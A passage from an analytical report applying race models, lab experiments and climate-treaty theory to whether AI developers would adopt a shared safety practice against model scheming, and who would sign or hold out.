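| Laggard, if the leader pauses | *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 1.88 | 0.76 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 4.17 | 2.16 |

With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses if the laggard does, however bad a catastrophe would be, and it pauses alone once the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, exceeds about 0.16. The laggard joins a pausing leader only if a catastrophe is nearly twice as bad as a safe win is good. Each state's expected payoff at *C* = 1 shows why.

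| Choices | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Only the leader races | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Both race | 0.54 | 0.01 |

If both states pause, the laggard has an 18% chance of winning. Racing alone raises this to 32%, which is enough to justify a 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe. Two equal states each have a 50% chance under a joint pause, and racing alone would raise a state's chance to 68%. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe, racing alone has a value of 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 from pausing together. Equal states can therefore keep a pause that a distant laggard would abandon, but they can also get stuck in a race because neither wants to pause while the other continues.

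The leader is the more careful developer only when its lead is large enough. At *C* = 1, a joint pause can hold while the lead is below about 0.06. Between 0.06 and 0.15, the laggard abandons the pause and the leader races too, because its lead is too small for it to pause alone. Above 0.15, the laggard still races, but the leader is far enough ahead to pause anyway.

This creates a problem for conditional pledges. With a lead of 0.3 and *C* = 1, suppose the leader promises to pause only if the laggard does. A laggard that believed this would agree, because it would get 0.18 from a joint pause and 0.01 from a joint race. But if the laggard refused, the leader would get 0.63 by pausing anyway and 0.54 by racing. A laggard that understood this could race and expect the leader to pause. The leader would need some way to commit itself to racing if the laggard refused.

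The laggard is more willing to join a pause when there is less to win. With *W* halved to 0.5, it joins once the cost of catastrophe, *C*, exceeds 0.44 rather than 1.88, so it would keep a joint pause at *C* = 1. More certainty about who will win makes it less willing. With σ at 0.1, the laggard joins only if *C* is above 3.9, while the leader pauses alone at any *C*.

The thresholds are useful mainly for comparing the leader with the laggard, because their values depend on assumptions that don't fit safety practices well. A pause in this model removes all the risk, whereas a training method that makes scheming less likely would remove only some of it. The model also uses 0.15 for both the risk from racing and the capability gained by racing, but a safety practice could give up little capability and remove much of the risk, or the reverse.

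### Laggards that gamble

A laggard may also decide that the race isn't worth the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when this happens, using a model in which two states learn about a technology over time, so a laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version is riskier until the state has fully mastered the technology. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*W* and a disaster is worth −1 to each state.

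Suppose a laggard expects to lose safely if it waits, while using its technology now gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing safely. If a safe loss is *W* worse than winning and a disaster is 1 worse, the gamble is worthwhile when 0.4*W* is more than 0.1, so when *W* is above 0.25. If the laggard's chance of winning is only 5% and the risk of disaster is still 10%, it gambles only when *W* is above two thirds.

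The full model, which allows for catching up and for the leader's responses, shows a similar pattern. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard cuts corners when the rivals are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader's capability. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't cut corners unless it catches up. Laggards are therefore most dangerous when they have a real chance of winning and would lose that chance by being careful.

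Stafford and colleagues find that such a laggard can make the leader less careful too, because the leader sometimes uses a riskier version of its own technology to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When the winner's advantage is large and the laggard is capable, two evenly matched rivals can be safer than a leader and a laggard, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie is always the worst case. The results differ because learning more never makes a team safer in that model.

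Safety improvements can also backfire in this model. In one example with a low winner's advantage, neither state uses the riskiest version available to it if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but could make a disaster more likely overall. An anti-scheming method might have this effect if it persuaded developers to deploy models they would otherwise have kept back.

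### Why firms may want common rules

The last two models are about states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. With more firms in the race, each devotes more of its resources to speed, so the race goes faster and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

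If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe costs everyone 3, and the winner has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6. But a firm that lets an equally reckless rival win gets −1.2, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody raced, but each does better by racing if the others do.

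This gives firms a selfish reason to support rules that bind them all. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the paper, there is also a benefit if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety. Its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Under these conditions, a developer might gain from committing before anyone else has signed. In Roussel and colleagues' example, by contrast, the leader's pause gives a distant laggard its best chance to race. The results may differ because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' firms can slow down a little, while Roussel and colleagues' states must either pause or race.

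Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that richer firms always reach AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Additional resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each spends more on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many.

Armstrong and colleagues get a similar result for the number of competitors when every capability is public. With *W* = 1 and capabilities up to 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Only the runner-up limits the leader's safety, but the runner-up is more likely to be close behind when there are more teams. A two-player model can therefore be a fair guide to a race with one close rival and several distant ones. It is a worse guide when several rivals are close, because any of them could break a pause.

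### If developers disagree about the risk

All the calculations above assume that the leader and the laggard agree about how dangerous the technology is. Real developers may disagree, and in these models the less worried one can determine how safe the race is.

In the example above from Armstrong and colleagues, the lead is 0.2, the winner's advantage is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4. If the runner-up thinks every chance of disaster is a tenth smaller than the leader does, it expects a payoff of 0.28 from overtaking with a safety of just under 0.2, and 0.23 from staying behind. The leader must then lower its safety to about 0.29 to keep the runner-up from overtaking. If the runner-up thinks the risks are a fifth smaller, the leader must lower its safety to 0.2. It never has to go lower, because at that level even a rival that drops all its precautions can't overtake it.

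How worried the leader is hardly matters in this example, as long as it believes there is some risk. It will choose the most safety that still lets it win, and the runner-up's beliefs determine how much that is. Convincing a sceptical laggard that scheming is dangerous could therefore do more for the leader's safety than convincing the leader.

We can also give each of Roussel and colleagues' states its own estimate of *C*. With a lead of 0.3, a leader that estimates *C* at 3 can't keep a joint pause with a laggard that estimates it at 1, since the laggard's estimate must be at least 1.88. The leader would pause alone. If the estimates are swapped, both join, because the laggard's estimate is high enough and the leader's threshold is very low. Between equal states, both estimates must be above 0.76, so one lower estimate is enough to end the pause. Roussel and colleagues assume that both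 sides know *C*, and suggest that future models should include differing beliefs about it.

How safely a careful developer acts also depends on how careful its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider rivals that differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies might mind it more than autocracies. The more careful state acts less safely when racing a less careful state than when racing one like itself. A leader might thus be cautious against one rival and take more risks against another that is equally far behind.

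### When the penalty is larger than the lead

In the market-share calculations, the leader seemed to have the most to lose, while in these models it seems best able to be careful. The two results are consistent because the effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the lead. In the reference's illustration, where A leads B by 10 to 9, A can accept a penalty of 0.5 and stay ahead whatever B does, but a penalty of 2 drops it to 8 and lets B overtake.

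B may still choose not to overtake A. Suppose that the full practice removes all the risk, and that adopting half of it carries half the penalty and removes half the risk. To beat A's score of 8, B has to drop slightly more than half of the practice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so B would be accepting a risk of just over 50%. If the winner's advantage is below 0.5, B stays behind, and A can therefore adopt the whole practice even though the penalty is twice its lead.

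That conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous it is to go without the practice. If doing so carries a 15% risk, B needs to accept only a 7.5% chance of disaster to overtake. In general, B stays behind if

*W* ≤ *r* × (1 + *C*) × (lead / penalty)

where *r* is the risk without the practice. With *r* = 0.15 and *C* = 1, B stays behind only if the winner's advantage is below 0.15. With *C* = 9, the limit rises to 0.75. A leader whose penalty exceeds its lead is therefore relying on its rival to fear a catastrophe. If the penalty is smaller than the lead, it doesn't need to.

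Race models count only the final prize, so they make even this easier for the leader than it might be in reality. In the earlier market worth $100 billion a year, the 0.5-unit penalty would still cost A about $11 billion in revenue for each year that it adopts the practice alone. If one year of the practice removed a 15% chance of catastrophe, A would gain financially only if the catastrophe would cost it more than about $75 billion.

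## What changes when the race runs over time and progress is partly hidden?

In most of the race models so far, each developer decides once. Real developers can revise their decisions every month in response to what rivals do. A leader could slow down, watch whether the laggard does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. A conditional pledge might then hold without a contract, because anyone who broke it would restart the race. But if a developer can work in secret for months, its rivals respond too late.

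### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, the month when Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing the frontier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would pace their development without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, where 1 is racing and 0 is a pause. A firm's capability is its starting level plus all the progress it has made since.

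A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm that races.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

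Until a disaster occurs, a firm earns profit at a rate of exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance equally. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and time is in years. If one firm races for a year while its rival stands still, its profit rises by 65% and the rival's falls by 26%. If both race for a year, each firm's profit rises by 22%.

### When pacing together beats racing

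Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both advance at speed *g*, they stay on the threshold and take no risk. Their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of *r*, the future is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster but may end in a disaster. With a constant hazard λ (lambda), racing is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good when

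λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* = 0.5, α − β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, the cut-off is a hazard of 0.1, or a little under a 10% chance of disaster a year. At that hazard, pacing and racing are each worth five years of current profit. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is still worth five years, but racing is worth only four. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

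This condition compares two outcomes, but it doesn't tell us which one the firms will reach. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and find three regions:

- **Only racing:** if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
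- **Both:** from there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Only pacing:** above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the example, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.25. The lower one equals the payoff cut-off because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing together by racing, so no promise or threat can hold it to less. The upper one depends on whether a leader would slow down while its rival keeps racing.

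The boundaries differ because a slowdown costs a firm less when its rival also slows down. A firm that briefly slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, but it gets back (1 − *g*)β of that if its rival does the same. A conditional pledge is therefore most useful between the two boundaries, where the firms would gain by slowing down together but neither would slow down if its rival kept racing.

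Faster safety research lowers both boundaries when the hazard is constant. If *g* rises to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so a hazard of 0.15 now rules out racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history of the race. Each firm can then promise to pace as long as both have always paced, and to race forever once either has raced. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the firms can sustain permanent pacing from the threshold exactly when both prefer it to racing. The threat to race forever is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium at those hazards.

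### What the leader gives up by waiting

In the pacing strategy, a laggard always races until it draws level with the leader. A leader races until it is a chosen distance, possibly zero, above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the laggard reaches its level. If the threshold gets there first, the leader advances with it while the laggard closes the gap. If the laggard gets there first, both wait for the threshold, as long as it isn't too far behind. A leader may also do best by never pausing.

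A leader that stops loses its entire lead. When β is 0.3, a lead of one year's racing makes its profit 35% higher than against a level rival, and that extra profit shrinks to nothing as the laggard catches up. The leader also gives up the growth that racing would have brought. In return, it avoids the danger, and its rival may pace beside it.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example, using different parameter values, of a leader on the threshold with a small lead. Racing straight away is worth 0.345 times the leader's current rate of profit. Slowing down until the laggard draws level is worth 0.340 if the laggard then keeps racing. By their formulas, it is worth about 0.370 if both firms pace from then on. The leader gains by slowing down only if it expects the laggard to stop racing once they are level.

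The same calculation gives the length of the lead that a firm on the threshold would give up in the earlier example. Leads are measured in months of racing, and pacing together is worth 5 in every row.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing | Longest lead the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 2 months |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 11 months |
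| 0.20 | 3.3 | 26 months |
| Above 0.25 | Below 2.9 | Any lead |

At a hazard of 0.15, a leader that is six months ahead waits for the laggard, while one that is 18 months ahead keeps racing. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a longer lead makes the leader more careful. Here the leader earns money from its lead every year, so a longer lead is more expensive to give up.

The result also depends on the laggard being free to race. A laggard below the threshold adds no danger, so it has no safety reason to slow down. If an agreement held both firms to speed *g*, the gap would stay the same, and a leader on the threshold would gain from pacing at any hazard above 0.1, however long its lead. But by agreeing, the laggard would lose its chance to catch up.

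Pausing can also become unattractive if both firms are well above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.15, firms that are level with each other pause only if safety will catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they race, because a pause stops their growth while their existing systems remain dangerous. Firms that would have kept a pledge made early might therefore refuse the same pledge later.

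The model leaves out some things that matter for an anti-scheming pledge. Its firms can reduce danger only by slowing down, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they do. A better training method might instead raise the safety threshold, perhaps with only a small loss of capability. The model also has only two firms, and both know exactly where the threshold is.

### Progress that rivals can't see

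Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new capability stays inside the firm for a fixed time before deployment. Until it is deployed, rivals can't see it, and it produces neither profit nor danger. The firms start level and have been pacing.

If one firm secretly starts to race, it builds a lead equal to (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival notices. With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month lag, the lead is three months of racing. If the rival then races too, both firms move at full speed and the gap stays the same. The firm that broke the agreement keeps its extra profit until a disaster ends the race.

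A longer lag makes this more tempting. With the earlier parameter values, their formula implies that pacing can hold with a lag of up to about four months if the hazard is 0.11, eight months if it is 0.12 and 22 months if it is 0.15. Pacing can't hold at any lag if the hazard is below 0.1, but it can hold at every lag once the hazard reaches 0.25, because the danger alone is then enough to make a firm pace. Racing together also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so more openness can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

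A rival's unreleased model may also have overtaken the leader already. If racing speed is 14 points a year on Epoch's index and *g* is 0.5, a rival that secretly raced while the leader paced could erase September's two-point lead in about three and a half months.

This uncertainty could break a pacing arrangement even if nobody cheats. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind should race. A leader that wrongly believes it has fallen behind might therefore speed up, and its rival could see this as a broken promise.

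Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest having an evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company. The evaluator could report how capable unreleased models are without making them available to rivals.

The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is doubtful, especially for scheming, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. If danger begins during internal use, a company that races secretly takes on the risk before earning any extra profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But the company could also use the hidden model to speed up its own research, and its secret lead would grow faster than the formula implies.

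### How much a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies that compete for a single commercial prize instead of earning more each year. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. More research brings the companies sooner to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

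Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize. In Gan's main example, each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The assumed three-point penalty is equivalent to about 2.6 months. A leader two points ahead of two level rivals has a 36% chance of winning, which drops to 32% if it adopts the practice alone. For a laggard eight points behind two level rivals, the chance drops from 23% to 20%. As in the market-share formula, the leader loses slightly more percentage points and the laggard loses a slightly larger proportion of its chance. Losing first place makes little difference here because the odds depend on the gap in months, not on rank.

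The value of a head start in this example follows from assumptions. Gan chose the value so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research when doing so carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25%, Gan's equations imply that a year's head start multiplies the odds by only about 1.12, instead of 2.5.

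Gan also calculates how much one company can achieve alone. In the 75% example, if one company almost stops capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the risk would be 6%.

Because the companies are identical, we can't tell from these results whether a leader's restraint has more effect than a laggard's, and Gan lists observable leads among the features that could change the outcome. Applying Gan's formula for rivals' responses to unequal companies does suggest a difference. With the prize in the main example, a small slowdown by one company makes a rival slow down too if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of winning, and speed up if its chance is smaller. A distant laggard might therefore speed up in response to a leader's restraint, while a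 leader might slow down a little if a laggard did.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in this kind of race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

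A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, but might suffer a setback that took away everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The results on position come from analyses they added afterwards.

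When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, players who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option. Each step of lead reduced the odds by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice.

The same estimates show the opposite pattern after both players had chosen unsafely. Each step of lead then raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 23%. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, gave weak evidence that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafely. The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim in the paper's title. The rival's last move had a clearer effect. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safely, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds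 that the player would choose unsafely next by about 80%.

Winners also made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe choices moved players forward faster and helped them win, so this gap doesn't show that being ahead makes people reckless.

The rules also gave a losing player little reason to be careful, because only the winner, or players tied for first, could suffer a setback. A player who was sure to lose could choose the unsafe option every round and collect the higher payments without risk. In a race with a shared risk, a laggard's own recklessness could harm it even if it lost. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's behaviour than that laggards would ignore a danger to themselves.

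### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Human players did so 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

Pham and colleagues compared the choices two small OpenAI models made at different ranks in races with three to five players. In some races, they told the model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks.

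| Model and instructions | Unsafe when first or tied for first | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no added instruction | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no added instruction | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano chose unsafely more often when it was behind, but with the added instruction about risk, it did so more often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arose because players that kept choosing unsafely moved into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position, and the instruction changed both models' behaviour far more than position did.

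We also don't know how well the models followed the race. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. A player that often gets the current state wrong might not know whether it is ahead.

Neither experiment randomly assigned head starts, which would have separated the effect of being ahead from the effect of the choices that put a player there.

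## Who would sign a threshold agreement first, and who would hold out?

A developer that is asked to sign a threshold agreement has to work out what will happen if it refuses. The agreement may fail, and then everyone carries on as before. Or it may go ahead anyway, and the developer can sell a full-strength model against rivals that have weakened theirs. A developer that cares about its sales and its survival should sign if

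share if it signs × chance of no catastrophe if it signs ≥ share if it refuses × chance of no catastrophe if it refuses

This rule treats a catastrophe as the loss of the whole business. A developer that thinks a catastrophe would be worse than that has more reason to sign.

The table applies this to the reference's illustration. Each signatory loses 2 units of capability, and the other developers lose nothing.

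| Signatories | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all four | 70.4% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| A and B | 57.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 1.0% |
| A, B and C | 69.6% | 25.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

C starts three units behind A. Once A and B accept the penalty, C is only one unit behind A and level with B, and its share grows sixfold. Joining them would return C's share to about 3.5%, so C loses 17.5 percentage points by signing if the agreement would go ahead without it.

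If the agreement needs all three signatures, C is pivotal and can't get the 21%. It has 3.51% of the market if it refuses and 3.47% if it signs. A, B and C each lose about 1.1% of their own share compared with no agreement, and D gains those customers. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the agreement, all three gain by signing as long as the practice cuts it to just under 9% or lower.

### Which refusals the others could tolerate

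A developer can be pivotal because of the written threshold, or in practice because the others wouldn't want to continue without it. In the next table, the first three rows are for an agreement between A, B and C, and the last is for an agreement between all four. The final column compares the remaining signatories' sales with their sales under no agreement.

| Developer that refuses | Its share if it signs | Its share if the others go ahead | Part of its own share that each remaining signatory loses |
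|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.6% | 94.4% | 82% |
| B | 25.6% | 71.8% | 62% |
| C | 3.5% | 21.0% | 19% |
| D | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

B would gain the most from refusing, but A probably wouldn't go ahead without it. A would lose 62% of its sales, so it would go ahead without B only if it thought the practice removed an enormous risk. B and C have even less reason to go ahead without A. In this example, C, the second laggard, is the most likely to hold out. It is close enough to the others to profit from their restraint, and A and B might go ahead without it, accepting a 19% loss to make the technology safer.

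A has good reason to sign early if its pledge takes effect only once B and C have joined. If A accepted the penalty alone, it would have 24.4% of the market. B's signature would add 33 percentage points, C's another 13 and D's less than 1. Making the pledge conditional on B and C therefore protects nearly all of A's business, and A does not take on the penalty until both have joined.

Signing first is different from slowing down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard has a reason to keep racing even when it hopes the leader will wait. If the laggard slowed down, the gap would widen, and the leader would have more to lose by waiting.

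### Distant laggards

If the other three have signed, signing lowers D's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, or about $1.1 billion a year in the $100 billion market used earlier. But that is 86% of what D would sell as an outsider, so D might refuse if it depends on those sales. If D expects the agreement to fail, it can sign without losing any sales. An early signature from a developer far behind the leaders is therefore weak evidence that it would adopt the practice.

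D's signature also adds little safety if the danger comes from the most capable systems, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it adds more if any company can cause the catastrophe, as in Gan's.

Economists have found a similar pattern in models of climate treaties. In *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012) let countries differ in how much they gain from emissions and how much climate damage they suffer. Large agreements can then hold without payments between members, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, and these countries hardly contribute to the common good. They conclude that, without payments, a small agreement among countries that contribute more is always better than a large one among countries that contribute little.

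A threshold that only counts signatures can therefore fail to restrain the leading developer. If the rule were "any three of the four", B, C and D could bring the agreement into force by themselves, and A would have 95% of the market with no restraint on the most capable model. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, combined a count of parties with an emissions test, for this or a similar reason. According to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, it needed 55 parties, including developed countries that had produced more than 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

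After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the Kyoto Protocol couldn't meet its emissions threshold without Russia, which accounted for 17% of the emissions counted. Russia ratified it in 2004. *Flexible Integration*, a paper on participation rules, uses this case to argue that such a threshold can reduce free riding, since a country whose participation is needed can't refuse to join and still benefit from the others' cuts. But the threshold was also low enough for the treaty to take effect without the United States.

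The larger the penalty, the further behind a laggard must be before the others can ignore it. With a penalty of 5 instead of 2, A, B and C would drop to 5, 4 and 2. D would then be level with B and have 21% of the market.

### What each developer wants from the rules

An equal fixed penalty for all four developers leaves their ranking and market shares unchanged, which suits A. A laggard would prefer a rule that applies only above a capability threshold set just above its own level. B would have 66% of the market if the rule covered only A. C does best when the rule covers A and B, and D does best when it covers A, B and C. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. An equal penalty does protect A's lead, although A's rivals lose nothing they already had.

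Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to climate negotiations about a similar choice. Delegates from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters, much as A wants B and C to join but can do without D. Those from small countries with little bargaining power wanted a large minimum membership. Delegates from countries in transition preferred low emission thresholds, which would let a treaty start without their signature. C would likewise want an agreement that A and B can start by themselves. The parallel is loose, because these countries also differ in wealth and in how much they have polluted, but the survey suggests that negotiators consider whether their signature will be decisive.

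A hold-out can bargain over the threshold before it decides whether to sign. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) models negotiations in which countries choose the threshold themselves. Requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power may get a rule that lets it free ride.

### Agreements among equal and unequal countries

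These treaty models usually apply two tests to an agreement with *n* members, which Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, trace to earlier work on cartels:

- **Internal stability:** each member's costs are no higher than they would be if it left and the other *n* − 1 stayed.
- **External stability:** each outsider's costs are no higher than they would be if it joined and made the membership *n* + 1.

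Suppose that every tonne of emissions costs each country 1 unit, wherever it is emitted, and that cutting *x* tonnes costs the country making the cut *x*²/2 units. A country outside the agreement considers only the harm to itself, so it cuts 1 tonne. Members consider the harm to all *n* of them, so each cuts *n* tonnes.

If one of four members leaves, it cuts 1 tonne instead of 4, and the other three cut 3 tonnes each instead of 4. It saves 7.5 in costs and suffers 6 in extra harm, so it leaves. With three members, the saving and the extra harm are both 4, so none gains by leaving. Under Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's assumptions, a stable agreement therefore has at most three members, however many countries there are. Using two other models, Barrett (1994) similarly found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements can do little better than no cooperation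 when many countries share a resource.

A threshold changes the result because a country that leaves can't count on the others to continue. If ten countries agree that all ten must take part, each cuts 10 tonnes, at an extra cost of 49.5. A country that left would end the agreement and suffer 90 more in harm, so all ten gain by staying.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, explain why countries would choose a minimum participation rule for themselves. In their model, the negotiations determine both the minimum and the number of signatories. Only some of the countries join the resulting agreement, which depends on the minimum to hold together.

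Without payments between countries, inequality mostly doesn't help them reach an agreement, even though a country with more at stake could take the lead. Suppose each tonne of emissions does harm of 1 to one country and 2 to another. Their combined harm is 3 per tonne, so a joint agreement requires each to cut 3 tonnes. For the country that suffers less, this costs 4 more than acting alone but reduces its harm by only 3 more, so it refuses. By the same formulas, the two can agree only if the larger harm is less than about 1.4 times the smaller. A developer that worries little about scheming is in a similar position to the country that suffers less if a more worried rival sets the penalty.

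Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find that such a pair is the only possible mixed agreement when countries differ only in the harm they suffer. When they differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, a stable agreement has at most three members, all of the same type.

Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, get an even less hopeful result when each extra tonne of emissions does more harm than the last. If the countries are very unequal, a stable agreement includes only one type of country. Inequality can also break an agreement that would have been stable among equals, because an agreement is stable only if no type of member would gain by leaving.

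Most of the large gains in this literature come from models in which members can pay each other. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated 20 unequal nations that traded pollution permits, which work as side payments. He found that stable agreements could achieve 47% of the extra emission cuts that full cooperation would bring over no cooperation, compared with 5% for equal nations.

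The prediction that agreements will be small may also depend on how economists build the models. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small agreements comes from examples with particular mathematical forms. When Vosooghi, an economist at KU Leuven, drops the assumption that a country ignores how others will react when it joins or leaves, much larger agreements can hold.

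In the simple climate model, countries outside an agreement benefit from the cleaner air when others cut emissions, but they gain no new reason to pollute. In the AI market, when A and B weaken their models, C benefits from the added safety and also takes their customers. Without a threshold, AI developers are therefore probably more tempted to stay out than the countries in that model are.

### Would the others really let the agreement fail?

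C should sign a three-developer agreement only if it believes that A and B will abandon the safety practice if it refuses. Suppose an agreement between A and B alone would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. After accounting for that risk, A expects 63% of the market with no agreement and 56% with the two-developer agreement. A would therefore let the agreement fail if C refused, and so would B.

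Now suppose the agreement would cut the risk from 30% to 5%. A expects 49% with no agreement and 54% with it, and B gains too. They would go ahead without C, so C can refuse to sign and still get the lower risk and 21% of the market. The threat is therefore least credible when the practice removes the most risk.

A threshold agreement would be enough in Roussel and colleagues' "Trust" case, where each state would pause if it were sure that the other would too. It might not be enough in their "Subversion" case, where the laggard is far behind and the leader's threat to keep racing is empty. Barrett's second model, in which countries repeatedly renew their agreements, excludes such threats by ruling out punishments that all the countries would prefer to renegotiate.

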